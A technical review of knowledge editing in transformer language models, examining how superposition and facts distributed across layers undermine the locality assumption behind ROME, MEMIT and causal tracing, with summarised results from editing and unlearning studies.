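# Superposition and distributed storage as reasons why locality assumptions fail in knowledge editing

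## What knowledge editing assumes about where facts are stored

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained language model by rewriting a few of its weights, the numbers set during training. A company whose model still names a former chief executive could use it to put in the new name. Retraining a large model for one correction costs far too much, and training it a little further on the corrected sentence tends to make other answers worse. The best-known editing methods avoid both problems by relying on the locality assumption, which holds that a fact has an identifiable place in the weights, separate from other facts, so an editor can rewrite one fact after another without harming the rest. Distributed storage and superposition both count against this assumption. Distributed storage means that a single fact may depend on weights in several layers. Superposition means that a network may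 represent more features than it has dimensions, so that many facts share the same weights and directions.

### The path of a prompt

Editing research defines a fact narrowly, as a triple of subject, relation and object. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example "Paris, is located in, France". A model counts as knowing this if, after the prompt "Paris is located in", it gives "France" a high probability as the next word. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, note that word order matters, because "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

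The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that much of this research uses, has 28 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) works on one token position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that if $h^l$ is the vector at some position after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of attention and MLP,

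$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l .$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, and the model makes its prediction from this sum at the last token.

Meng and colleagues propose that a model answers a factual prompt in roughly three steps. First, attention in the early layers combines the tokens of the subject's name ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") at the last token of that name. MLP layers at that position then add properties of the subject to the residual stream. Finally, attention in the higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

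Because each layer only adds to a running sum, a fact need not be stored in a single layer. One layer could add all of "is in Seattle", or six layers could each add a sixth of it, and the sum would be the same.

### MLP layers as memories

An MLP layer does most of its computation with two matrices. The first expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length, and a nonlinear function then pushes many of the resulting numbers to zero or close to it. The second matrix, the down-projection, maps this hidden vector back to the original length.

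Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward layer as a lookup. Each entry of the hidden vector is a neuron. Its row in the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its row in the second matrix is the value that the layer adds to its output, in proportion to how well the text matches the pattern. To test this, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, retrieved the 25 training fragments that activated each neuron most strongly, and had graduate students look for what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as fragments that end in a range of times or fragments about television shows. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value promoted most also matched the word that followed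 its top fragment in up to 3.5 percent of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this reading in much the same form. But the original experiments already fit poorly with the idea that each fact has its own slot. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least roughly 68 percent of the examples, the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every single neuron in it.

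Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the lookup idea to individual facts. In BERT, an earlier model that fills in blanks, they scored each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer grew as they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent.

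This is about the strongest evidence for local storage, but it is weaker than it looks. Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the figure of four largely reflects that choice. And if most of the probability remains when those neurons are switched off, much of what supports the answer must lie elsewhere.

### An older kind of memory

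ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built, rests on a different and older model of storage, the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors, a key $q$ and a datum $x$, by multiplying each pair into a matrix and adding all the matrices together:

$$M = c \sum_p x_p q_p^{T} .$$

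To recall the datum that belongs to key $q_r$, one multiplies the matrix by that key, which gives

$$M q_r = c\,\lVert q_r \rVert^2 x_r + c \sum_{p \neq r} (q_p \cdot q_r)\, x_p .$$

The leading term is the wanted datum, up to scale. The sum after it adds every other datum in the memory, each weighted by the dot product of its key with $q_r$. If all keys are orthogonal (at right angles), these dot products are zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise, the result also includes some of the other data, which Kohonen called crosstalk. For example, if two keys have length one and a dot product of 0.1, recalling one datum also returns a tenth of the other.

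Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, wrote, "Traces add together in storage, they are not separated", and called the memory "interactive" for that reason. A year later Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) showed that choosing the matrix to minimize the squared error over all pairs relaxes the condition on the keys. They then need only be linearly independent, meaning that no key is a combination of the others. This is easy to satisfy as long as there are no more pairs than the keys have dimensions. With more pairs it is impossible, and a linear memory can in general return its contents only approximately.

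In ROME's use of this model, the key is the whole hidden vector that enters the down-projection, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, distinguish this "per-layer" interpretation from the "per-neuron" view of Geva and colleagues, which uses the same terms. A layer has as many keys as neurons on the per-neuron view, but infinitely many possible keys on the per-layer view. On the latter view, a fact has a direction across thousands of neurons, any of which may take part in many other facts.

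### What ROME and MEMIT do

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one fact into one MLP layer. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the key by running the subject's name through the model behind 50 short random prefixes and averaging the hidden vectors at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP layer returned it at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Needle as a tower. Finally, ROME computes, in closed form, a change to the layer's down-projection matrix that makes it return the new value for the key while disturbing the matrix's other contents as little as possible. ROME has no list of those contents, so it relies on statistics of the keys that Wikipedia text produces.

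Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once under the name MEMIT. MEMIT calculates the change each fact needs in the residual stream at the top of a chosen range of layers. It then works through the range from the bottom up, assigning each MLP layer a roughly equal part of the change still missing. After each layer it recomputes the keys for the next one, since an edit low in the stack alters the input to every later layer. The calculation balances the new key-value pairs against the old ones. The old pairs are again unknown, so the method assumes that a random sample of inputs can stand in for the keys already in memory. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the whole class and describes it in the same terms, as an edit to linear key-value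 memories.

ROME and MEMIT edit early-to-middle layers because of causal tracing, an experiment that corrupts the subject in a prompt and then restores one hidden state at a time to see where the right answer recovers. Averaged over many facts, the results pointed to MLP layers in that region at the subject's last token. For GPT-J, the MEMIT paper chose layers 3 to 8, and ROME's default is layer 6. To justify editing a single layer, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Users often take the layer as given. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments, used the default layer from a popular software library without running causal tracing.

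### How researchers test an edit

Most of the experiments use CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each record gives a false answer to replace a true one. The dataset uses false answers because they start out with low probability. A model may already assign a true correction fairly high probability, which makes the edit too easy. An edit, such as changing the location of Paris to Italy, has to pass three tests.

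The rewrite test uses the original prompt. Hase and colleagues define the rewrite score as the rise in the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} .$$

If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. The paraphrase test applies the same formula to other wordings, such as "Paris is situated in". The specificity test uses neighboring subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as Marseille, which should stay in France. Hase and colleagues score this from 1, if the probability of the new answer for Marseille has not changed, to 0, if it has changed as much as it can.

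Many papers call this last property "locality", but Benz and colleagues use that word for an edit confined to a small set of parameters. An edit can be local in their sense but not in the other, because changing a single matrix can disturb many answers.

ROME did well on all three tests. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Meng and colleagues found that editing made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100 percent of the original prompts and 96.4 percent of the paraphrases. For neighboring subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before any edit. Editing through knowledge neurons barely worked, raising the score on the original prompts from 22.2 percent to 28.7. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J also reached 100 percent on the original prompts, but the score for neighboring subjects fell from 83 percent to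 10.3.

These results are the best argument for the locality assumption, but they concern only one edit at a time. They show that changing one layer can override an answer, which doesn't establish whether that layer stored the old fact. The specificity test also depends on which neighboring subjects it checks. Another common benchmark, zsRE, checks a random fact from a large pool. Meng and colleagues judged it poor at detecting damage because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects by mistake.

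### Three claims and two objections

The locality assumption combines three claims that can fail separately. The first is that a fact is stored in a particular layer, or at most a narrow band of layers. The second is that the key for Paris is distinct enough from the key for Marseille that giving one a new value does not affect the other. The third is that edits can accumulate without harm, so that the thousandth works as well as the first and undoes no earlier edit.

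Distributed storage is an objection to the claim that each fact is stored in one place. MEMIT already departs from that claim in part, since it relies on the assumption that a range of layers is jointly responsible for recall. It still assumes that this range is narrow and the same for all facts.

Superposition is an objection to the other two. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a network of three neurons. Such a network can represent three features as directions at right angles to one another, but if it has to represent six, some of the directions must overlap, meaning that they are not orthogonal. The same would hold for the keys of facts, and Kohonen's crosstalk would then return, because changing the value for one key would also change the values for all keys that overlap with it. One such side effect may be too small to notice, but a long series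 of edits produces many of them. Overlap in this sense depends on the directions of the keys, not on whether they share neurons. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two entries but are orthogonal, so a count of shared neurons, like that of Dai and colleagues, cannot settle whether keys overlap.

Either condition could hold without the other, because one is about how many layers store a fact and the other is about how many facts share a direction within a layer.

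| | Weights that serve one fact | Weights that serve many facts |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in one place | Paris has its own direction in one layer. An edit there replaces the fact and touches nothing else. All three claims hold. | Paris sits in one layer, but its key leans toward Marseille's. The edit replaces the whole fact and moves Marseille a little. Superposition without distributed storage. |
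| A fact in many places | Paris has its own direction in each of six layers. An edit to one layer leaves five parts of the old fact behind, but Marseille stays put. Distributed storage without superposition. | Paris is spread over six layers and overlaps with other facts in each. An edit to one layer is incomplete and also leaks. |

Distributed storage can contribute to superposition in practice. If every fact takes up space in six layers, each of those layers has to hold six times as many facts as it would if the facts were divided evenly among those layers, with each stored in only one. The facts are then more likely to overlap.

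The accumulation claim has the most visible problems of the three, and distributed storage may also bear on it directly. When the MEMIT paper applied ROME 10,000 times in sequence to GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated zsRE facts fell from 27 percent to 0.9 percent, even though this test is thought to be insensitive to model damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that performance on neighboring subjects declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT when edits were made one at a time, though MEMIT held up better on most measures. The paper conjectures that rewriting a single layer makes the model less stable because the fact is stored in several. If so, repeated edits would do damage even in a model whose keys were all orthogonal.

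## Whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work

Causal tracing guided the choice of layers to edit in ROME and MEMIT. If each fact had its own place in the weights and tracing could find it, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact in 2023 and found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success. Later experiments on newer models mostly support their finding about causal tracing, but give conflicting results on whether a better way of locating facts would help.

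### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through a model three times. One of Hase and colleagues' examples is "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, called the clean run, GPT-J receives the unaltered prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the hidden vector that the model computes for each token at each layer.

In the second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. This removes most of the information about which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

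The third run starts from the same noisy input, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden vector with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector must have carried information about the answer. The tracing effect measures this recovery:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject, restored state}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised subject}).$$

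Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects. To compare facts, Hase and colleagues divide each effect by the gap between the clean and the noised probability, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if restoring one state brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, the result would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54.

To study MLP layers, experimenters restore only what those layers add to the residual stream. A single layer adds so little that restoring it alone has hardly any effect, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Experimenters therefore restore a window of adjacent layers, usually five or ten. With a window of five, the "effect at layer 10" is the effect of restoring layers 8 to 12 together.

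The window makes the location less exact and also biases it. A window of ten centered on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below layer 1, while a window centered on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 will therefore tend to look more important than layer 1. When Hase and colleagues shrank the window, the peaks for individual facts moved outward toward the first and last layers, so the layer that tracing assigns to a fact depends partly on the window size.

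Causal tracing changes activations without changing the weights. It shows where information about the answer is present while the model runs. ROME's choice of layer depends on the further inference that the weights at that location store the fact.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since there would be no point in looking for a fact the model hasn't stored. For each fact, they calculated the tracing effect at every layer with a window of five layers, using the largest effect across the prompt's tokens. For many facts, the effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 16 to 20.

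They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact into a single layer, repeating this at nine layers from the first to the last, and recorded each rewrite score. If the place of storage matters for editing, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there than facts with a weak one. The correlation at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with stronger effects were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

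Linear regressions across all layers measured the share of the variance in rewrite scores (R-squared) that the choice of layer and the tracing effect each explain. The choice of layer alone, which amounts to predicting each layer's average score, gave an R-squared of 0.947. The tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both, with a separate slope for tracing at each layer, gave 0.948, so once the layer was known, the tracing result for the individual fact explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variance.

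One possible explanation is that most facts are spread across so many layers that every edit reaches a layer containing part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. Adding tracing still raised R-squared only from 0.927 to 0.929. However, the filter may have excluded the most localized facts. A fact stored in exactly one middle layer should show a similar effect in all five windows that include that layer, and the filter allows only four.

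### Five editing problems

Perhaps location matters less for overwriting a fact than for something like erasing it. Hase and colleagues therefore defined five editing problems, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- Error Injection is the usual edit, which makes the model answer "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it produced when noise covered the subject.
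- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise covers the subject.

They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training with a cap on how far any weight can move. The five-layer methods could change exactly the layers that a tracing window had restored. Each cell in the table gives the R-squared for predicting the rewrite score, first from the layer alone and then with tracing added.

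| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.756 → 0.758 | 0.775 → 0.777 | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.677 → 0.678 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.751 → 0.752 | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.212 → 0.218 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.643 → 0.646 | 0.698 → 0.700 | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.925 → 0.925 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.383 → 0.393 | 0.424 → 0.436 | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.905 → 0.906 |
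| Fact Forcing | 0.697 → 0.724 | 0.634 → 0.666 | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.345 → 0.354 |

Tracing never added more than 3.2 points, and it added almost nothing for erasure, where one might expect it to help most. The largest gains came from fine-tuning in Fact Forcing, the problem most similar to causal tracing, since both start with a noised subject and the goal in both is to restore the true answer.

Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing results and edit success to the noise, by elimination. Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification aim at different answers and gave similar results, so the choice of answer doesn't seem to matter. Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification also gave similar results, although they push the same probability in opposite directions. The noisy input is the main remaining difference. But nobody needs to edit a model so that it recognizes a subject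 hidden by noise. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues found the same when they changed the model, the dataset and the method of locating facts. They repeated Error Injection and Fact Forcing in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and tracing added at most about 2 points. For ROME edits on zsRE, the layer alone explained 79.5 percent of the variance in rewrite scores and tracing alone explained 4.2 percent. They also tried representation zeroing, which starts from a clean prompt, sets the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero across five layers, and measures how much the answer's probability falls. The correlations with edit success were again close to zero.

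### How much there was to explain

The R-squared of 0.947 mostly reflects ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation explained by layer must be the gap between layer 28 and the others. That left little variation for tracing to explain. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report are consistent with this. Predicting scores from tracing alone, which is barely better than always guessing the average, gave a typical error of 0.315. Eight scores of one and a single score of zero have a standard deviation of 0.31. The correlation of −0.13 has a similar limitation, because it compares facts whose edits nearly all succeeded.

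The layer explained less of the variance with other methods and metrics. In Error Injection with MEMIT, it left 32 percent unexplained, and tracing accounted for 0.1 points of that. With ROME and the paraphrase score, the layer explained only 27.9 percent, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3. The best case for tracing, Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, looks somewhat stronger as a share of the variance the layer left unexplained: 3.2 of 36.6 points, or about 9 percent, which is a real but modest link.

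A higher R-squared also does not necessarily mean that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger, because each layer had its own slope and a negative slope improves the fit as much as a positive one. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, stronger tracing effects were associated with somewhat worse ROME edits at most layers.

This answers most of the objection but not all of it, because the layer's R-squared could also be low if the scores barely varied. That may be true of the neighborhood score, since for ROME the layer explained 1.1 percent of its variance and tracing added at most half a percentage point. A more convincing test needs a benchmark on which editing the wrong layer gives clearly worse results.

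### Retests on newer models

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They edited each fact at every layer in turn and recorded which layer gave the best rewrite accuracy for that fact. They then compared these layers with the single fixed layer that had the best average over all facts, which they call the golden layer.

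The difference on CounterFact was at most 0.013, again because the edits are easy. The choice of layer clearly mattered on WikiBio, a harder dataset, and the layers chosen by causal tracing did worse than the fixed layer. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, 0.826 with the fixed layer and 0.689 with layers chosen by causal tracing. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.930, 0.854 and 0.682.

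These numbers also limit what any method of locating individual facts could achieve. Datta and colleagues tried every layer for each fact and picked the best, so no rule for choosing a single layer could score higher with the same editing method. Picking the best layer for each fact gained 6 to 8 points over the fixed layer on WikiBio and much less on most other datasets. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is. The fixed layer differed between models, but within a model it could be found on one set of facts and then used for another.

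A more basic problem, which Benz and colleagues found, is that the traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. For prompts placing the Space Needle "in downtown" Seattle, the trace pointed to layer 18 with one phrasing and layer 14 with another. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. From this handful of examples, they conclude only that tracing may be unsuitable for picking out a single layer. But if rewording a prompt can shift the traced layer by eight for the same fact, the trace probably reflects the wording as well as the fact.

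*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small comparison that is more favorable to causal tracing. It used a Gemma 3 model and an editor in which a trained network produces the weight changes. Editing the layers chosen by tracing gave a success rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the last three layers. Tracing scored 4 points higher on the harder of two generalization measures but 2.4 points lower on the harder of two specificity measures. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include a fixed range of early-to-middle layers.

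Developers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method tested on six versions of three model architectures, traces 100 CounterFact prompts per model and selects the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect. Averaging over prompts and choosing a wide range of layers makes the procedure less sensitive to the problems that Benz and colleagues describe, but it does not locate each fact separately.

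### What causal tracing got right

Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to the last token of the subject's name, and on average ROME works better when it optimizes the MLP output at that token than at another. Hase and colleagues accept this as a success of tracing, but they note that the evidence consists of averages and that nobody had tested it on individual facts. They also found that the tracing effect at the last subject token did not predict which layer an edit would work in, and neither did the largest effect across tokens.

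Park and Jo checked the token position in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Information from the whole sentence is available at every token in these models, so facts might not be gathered at the end of the subject's name. Park and Jo traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, alongside two ordinary language models of similar size. In all four, they found an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, carried mainly by attention. The early peak was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models.

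Park and Jo then used an adapted MEMIT to edit 500 facts at once at various token positions. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and worked much worse after the subject. The best range of layers overlapped with the range found by causal tracing but did not match it exactly, so they chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

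Tracing is thus a reasonable guide to which token to edit at, a rough guide to which part of the network to edit, and a poor guide to the exact layer for an individual fact. Facts could still have specific locations. Hase and colleagues used tracing to measure where a fact is stored, so the lack of a link to editing success could mean that tracing locates facts incorrectly, or that it locates them correctly but an edit elsewhere can override them. They favor the second explanation. Testing which is right requires another way of locating facts, or a model in which their locations are known in advance.

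### Locating the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing measures the wrong thing. They call it an "output tracing" method because it scores each component by its effect on the final answer. These scores can favor components that extract the answer and format it as requested over those that look up the fact. Editing the extraction components may change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the underlying information intact.

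They instead looked for the layers where the information first appears. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the hidden vectors after each layer. They took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly to be where the lookup happens. CounterFact has too many different answers for this approach, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly into the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

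Guo and colleagues used these locations to edit Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned only the selected components to give a new answer, and made most of the competing selections equal in size. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the entire model, which supports Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup layers did better in several ways:

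- When the question about an athlete became multiple choice, the model gave the new answer far more often, by a margin of more than 40 percent over the other selections.
- Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested the other half. This brought back up to 63 percent of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers.
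- After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, they found it much less often.

Whether an edit counts as successful therefore depends on what one measures. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the model gives the new answer to the same prompt or a similar one, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer was gone. Location seems to matter more for removing a fact than for covering it up. The Fact Erasure results need not contradict this, because Fact Erasure only lowers the probability of an answer, which is possible without removing the information behind it.

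The evidence has limits. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport to a golfer, most selections performed about equally well. Their retraining test distinguished between methods only for the smaller sets of athletes, because the old answers came back too easily in the full-sport task and hardly at all in CounterFact. More importantly for the locality assumption, they found a set of MLP layers that serves a whole group of facts. This supports the idea that the lookup happens in a particular part of the network, but not that each fact has its own location.

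### Unlearning facts with a known location

If the problem lies in the methods for finding facts, it should disappear when the experimenter chooses where the facts are stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, a study of unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model without putting a new answer in its place. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which had to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors.

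Lee and colleagues began by testing three existing methods for locating knowledge. They used each method to rank the rows of the down-projection matrices (the "values" in Geva and colleagues' per-neuron view), then applied unlearning to the top 10 percent. Applying it to a random 10 percent of rows instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining knowledge in both models. In Llama, for example, random rows scored 0.529 on their measure of this trade-off, while the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525.

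Lee and colleagues then tested unlearning in a model where they knew which rows had been changed to store the facts. They trained the model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the remaining facts by changing only a random 10 percent of the rows. They tried to remove these facts through either the same rows or an equally large random set of other rows. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the choice of rows made no significant difference (all p-values were above 0.3), and in some cases the other rows did slightly better. The other rows also did about as well when Lee and colleagues trained the MLP layers directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts.

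This is strong evidence that one can suppress a fact without changing the weights that store it. But it doesn't test whether the layer matters, because both sets of rows came from the whole model and nearly every layer will have contained some of each. The experiment shows that one can compensate for a fact with neighboring weights, often in the same layer, but not whether one can do so in a distant layer. Lee and colleagues also caution that ordinary training updates every weight, so facts learned that way may behave differently.

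Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's license numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text mixed into the training could change all the weights.

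Boglioni and colleagues then used three current methods to try to remove half of the groups, and measured how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguished the weights that held those groups from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, even though it was very good at suppressing the answers. A simple method that received the correct weights in advance scored 0.915. It suppressed the answers at least as well as the best of the three and did less damage to the model's general abilities. One of the two lower-scoring methods was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT. For AlphaEdit, Boglioni and colleagues chose early-to-middle layers based on earlier work and did not run causal tracing.

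To test whether the information was really gone, they trained the models on details of other people and then prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten person. The method with the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone and license numbers, though, the best conventional method resisted this attack equally well.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues compared the trade-off between forgetting and retention, whereas the clearest advantage of targeting the right weights in the LACUNA experiments was that erased information stayed erased. Lee and colleagues also applied the same algorithm to the right and the wrong weights, which isolates the effect of location. In their main comparison, Boglioni and colleagues compared one algorithm that was given the right weights with three different algorithms that were not, so part of the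 advantage could come from the algorithm. Repeating the LACUNA experiment with the same algorithm and a random set of weights would help settle this.

In both cases the experimenters created the location. Their results show what an editor could gain if facts were stored in known places, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localized. Other properties besides location also affect how much harm an intervention does. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with the knowledge a model should keep. In experiments that varied only the model, keeping the data and algorithms fixed, models with less shared structure had a consistently better trade-off between forgetting and retention under all three unlearning algorithms.

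## How one fact is spread over several layers

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present, but not which layers had to process the subject before the model could answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested this by removing layers from the processing of the subject's name until the answer changed. In both models tested, a typical fact needed between five and seven layers, most of them early in the network.

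### Removing layers until the answer changes

The method changes only the hidden vectors at the tokens of the subject's name, such as "Angela Merkel" in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The other tokens pass through every layer as usual. The experiment tests which layers must process the name before the model can answer "German".

The first step finds the point where this processing can stop. An operation called lock takes the subject's hidden vectors after layer $\ell$ and copies them over the subject's vectors at every higher layer:

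$$h^{k}_{\text{subject}} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{\text{subject}} \quad \text{for every } k > \ell .$$

Later tokens can still attend to the subject, but its representation no longer changes from one layer to the next. Hochman and colleagues try this at each layer, from the bottom up. The first layer at which the model still answers correctly is where the subject needs no more processing. In the Merkel example, this is layer 9.

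Some of the layers below that point may still be unnecessary. A second operation, isolate, therefore passes the subject through only a chosen subset of layers. The first chosen layer receives the embedding, which is a token's vector before any layer has processed it. Each later one receives the output of the previous chosen layer.

The skipped layers must also be filled with something, because later tokens read from them. Hochman and colleagues fill them with the hidden vectors from a run on a counterfactual prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Any information later tokens get from a skipped layer is then about Gates and, if it affects the answer, should push the model toward "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for that answer.

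A greedy search chooses the subset of layers. Starting from the embedding, it makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. For Merkel, a jump to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. The search then restarts from the output of layer 4 and jumps to layer 8. It ends once locking the last chosen layer is enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that every layer in it is necessary, though a shorter path through other layers may exist.

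### What the paths look like

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, using only prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which processing can stop | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
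| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Excluding the embedding, the average path has about 4.9 layers in LLaMA and 7.0 in Qwen. Layer numbering starts at 0, so the average LLaMA path, which ends at layer 4.61, could have included 5.6 layers and skipped only 0.7 of them. The average Qwen path skipped 2 of about 9. "Non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of the paths skip no layers. The Merkel example, which skips seven layers, is far from typical.

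The more important result for editing is that the great majority of paths contain more than one layer. This fits poorly with the idea that a single layer recalls a fact by itself, and better with MEMIT, which edits six adjacent layers in GPT-J, about as many as these paths contain. But MEMIT uses the same range for every fact, while in both models some subjects needed processing until layer 15 or even 20.

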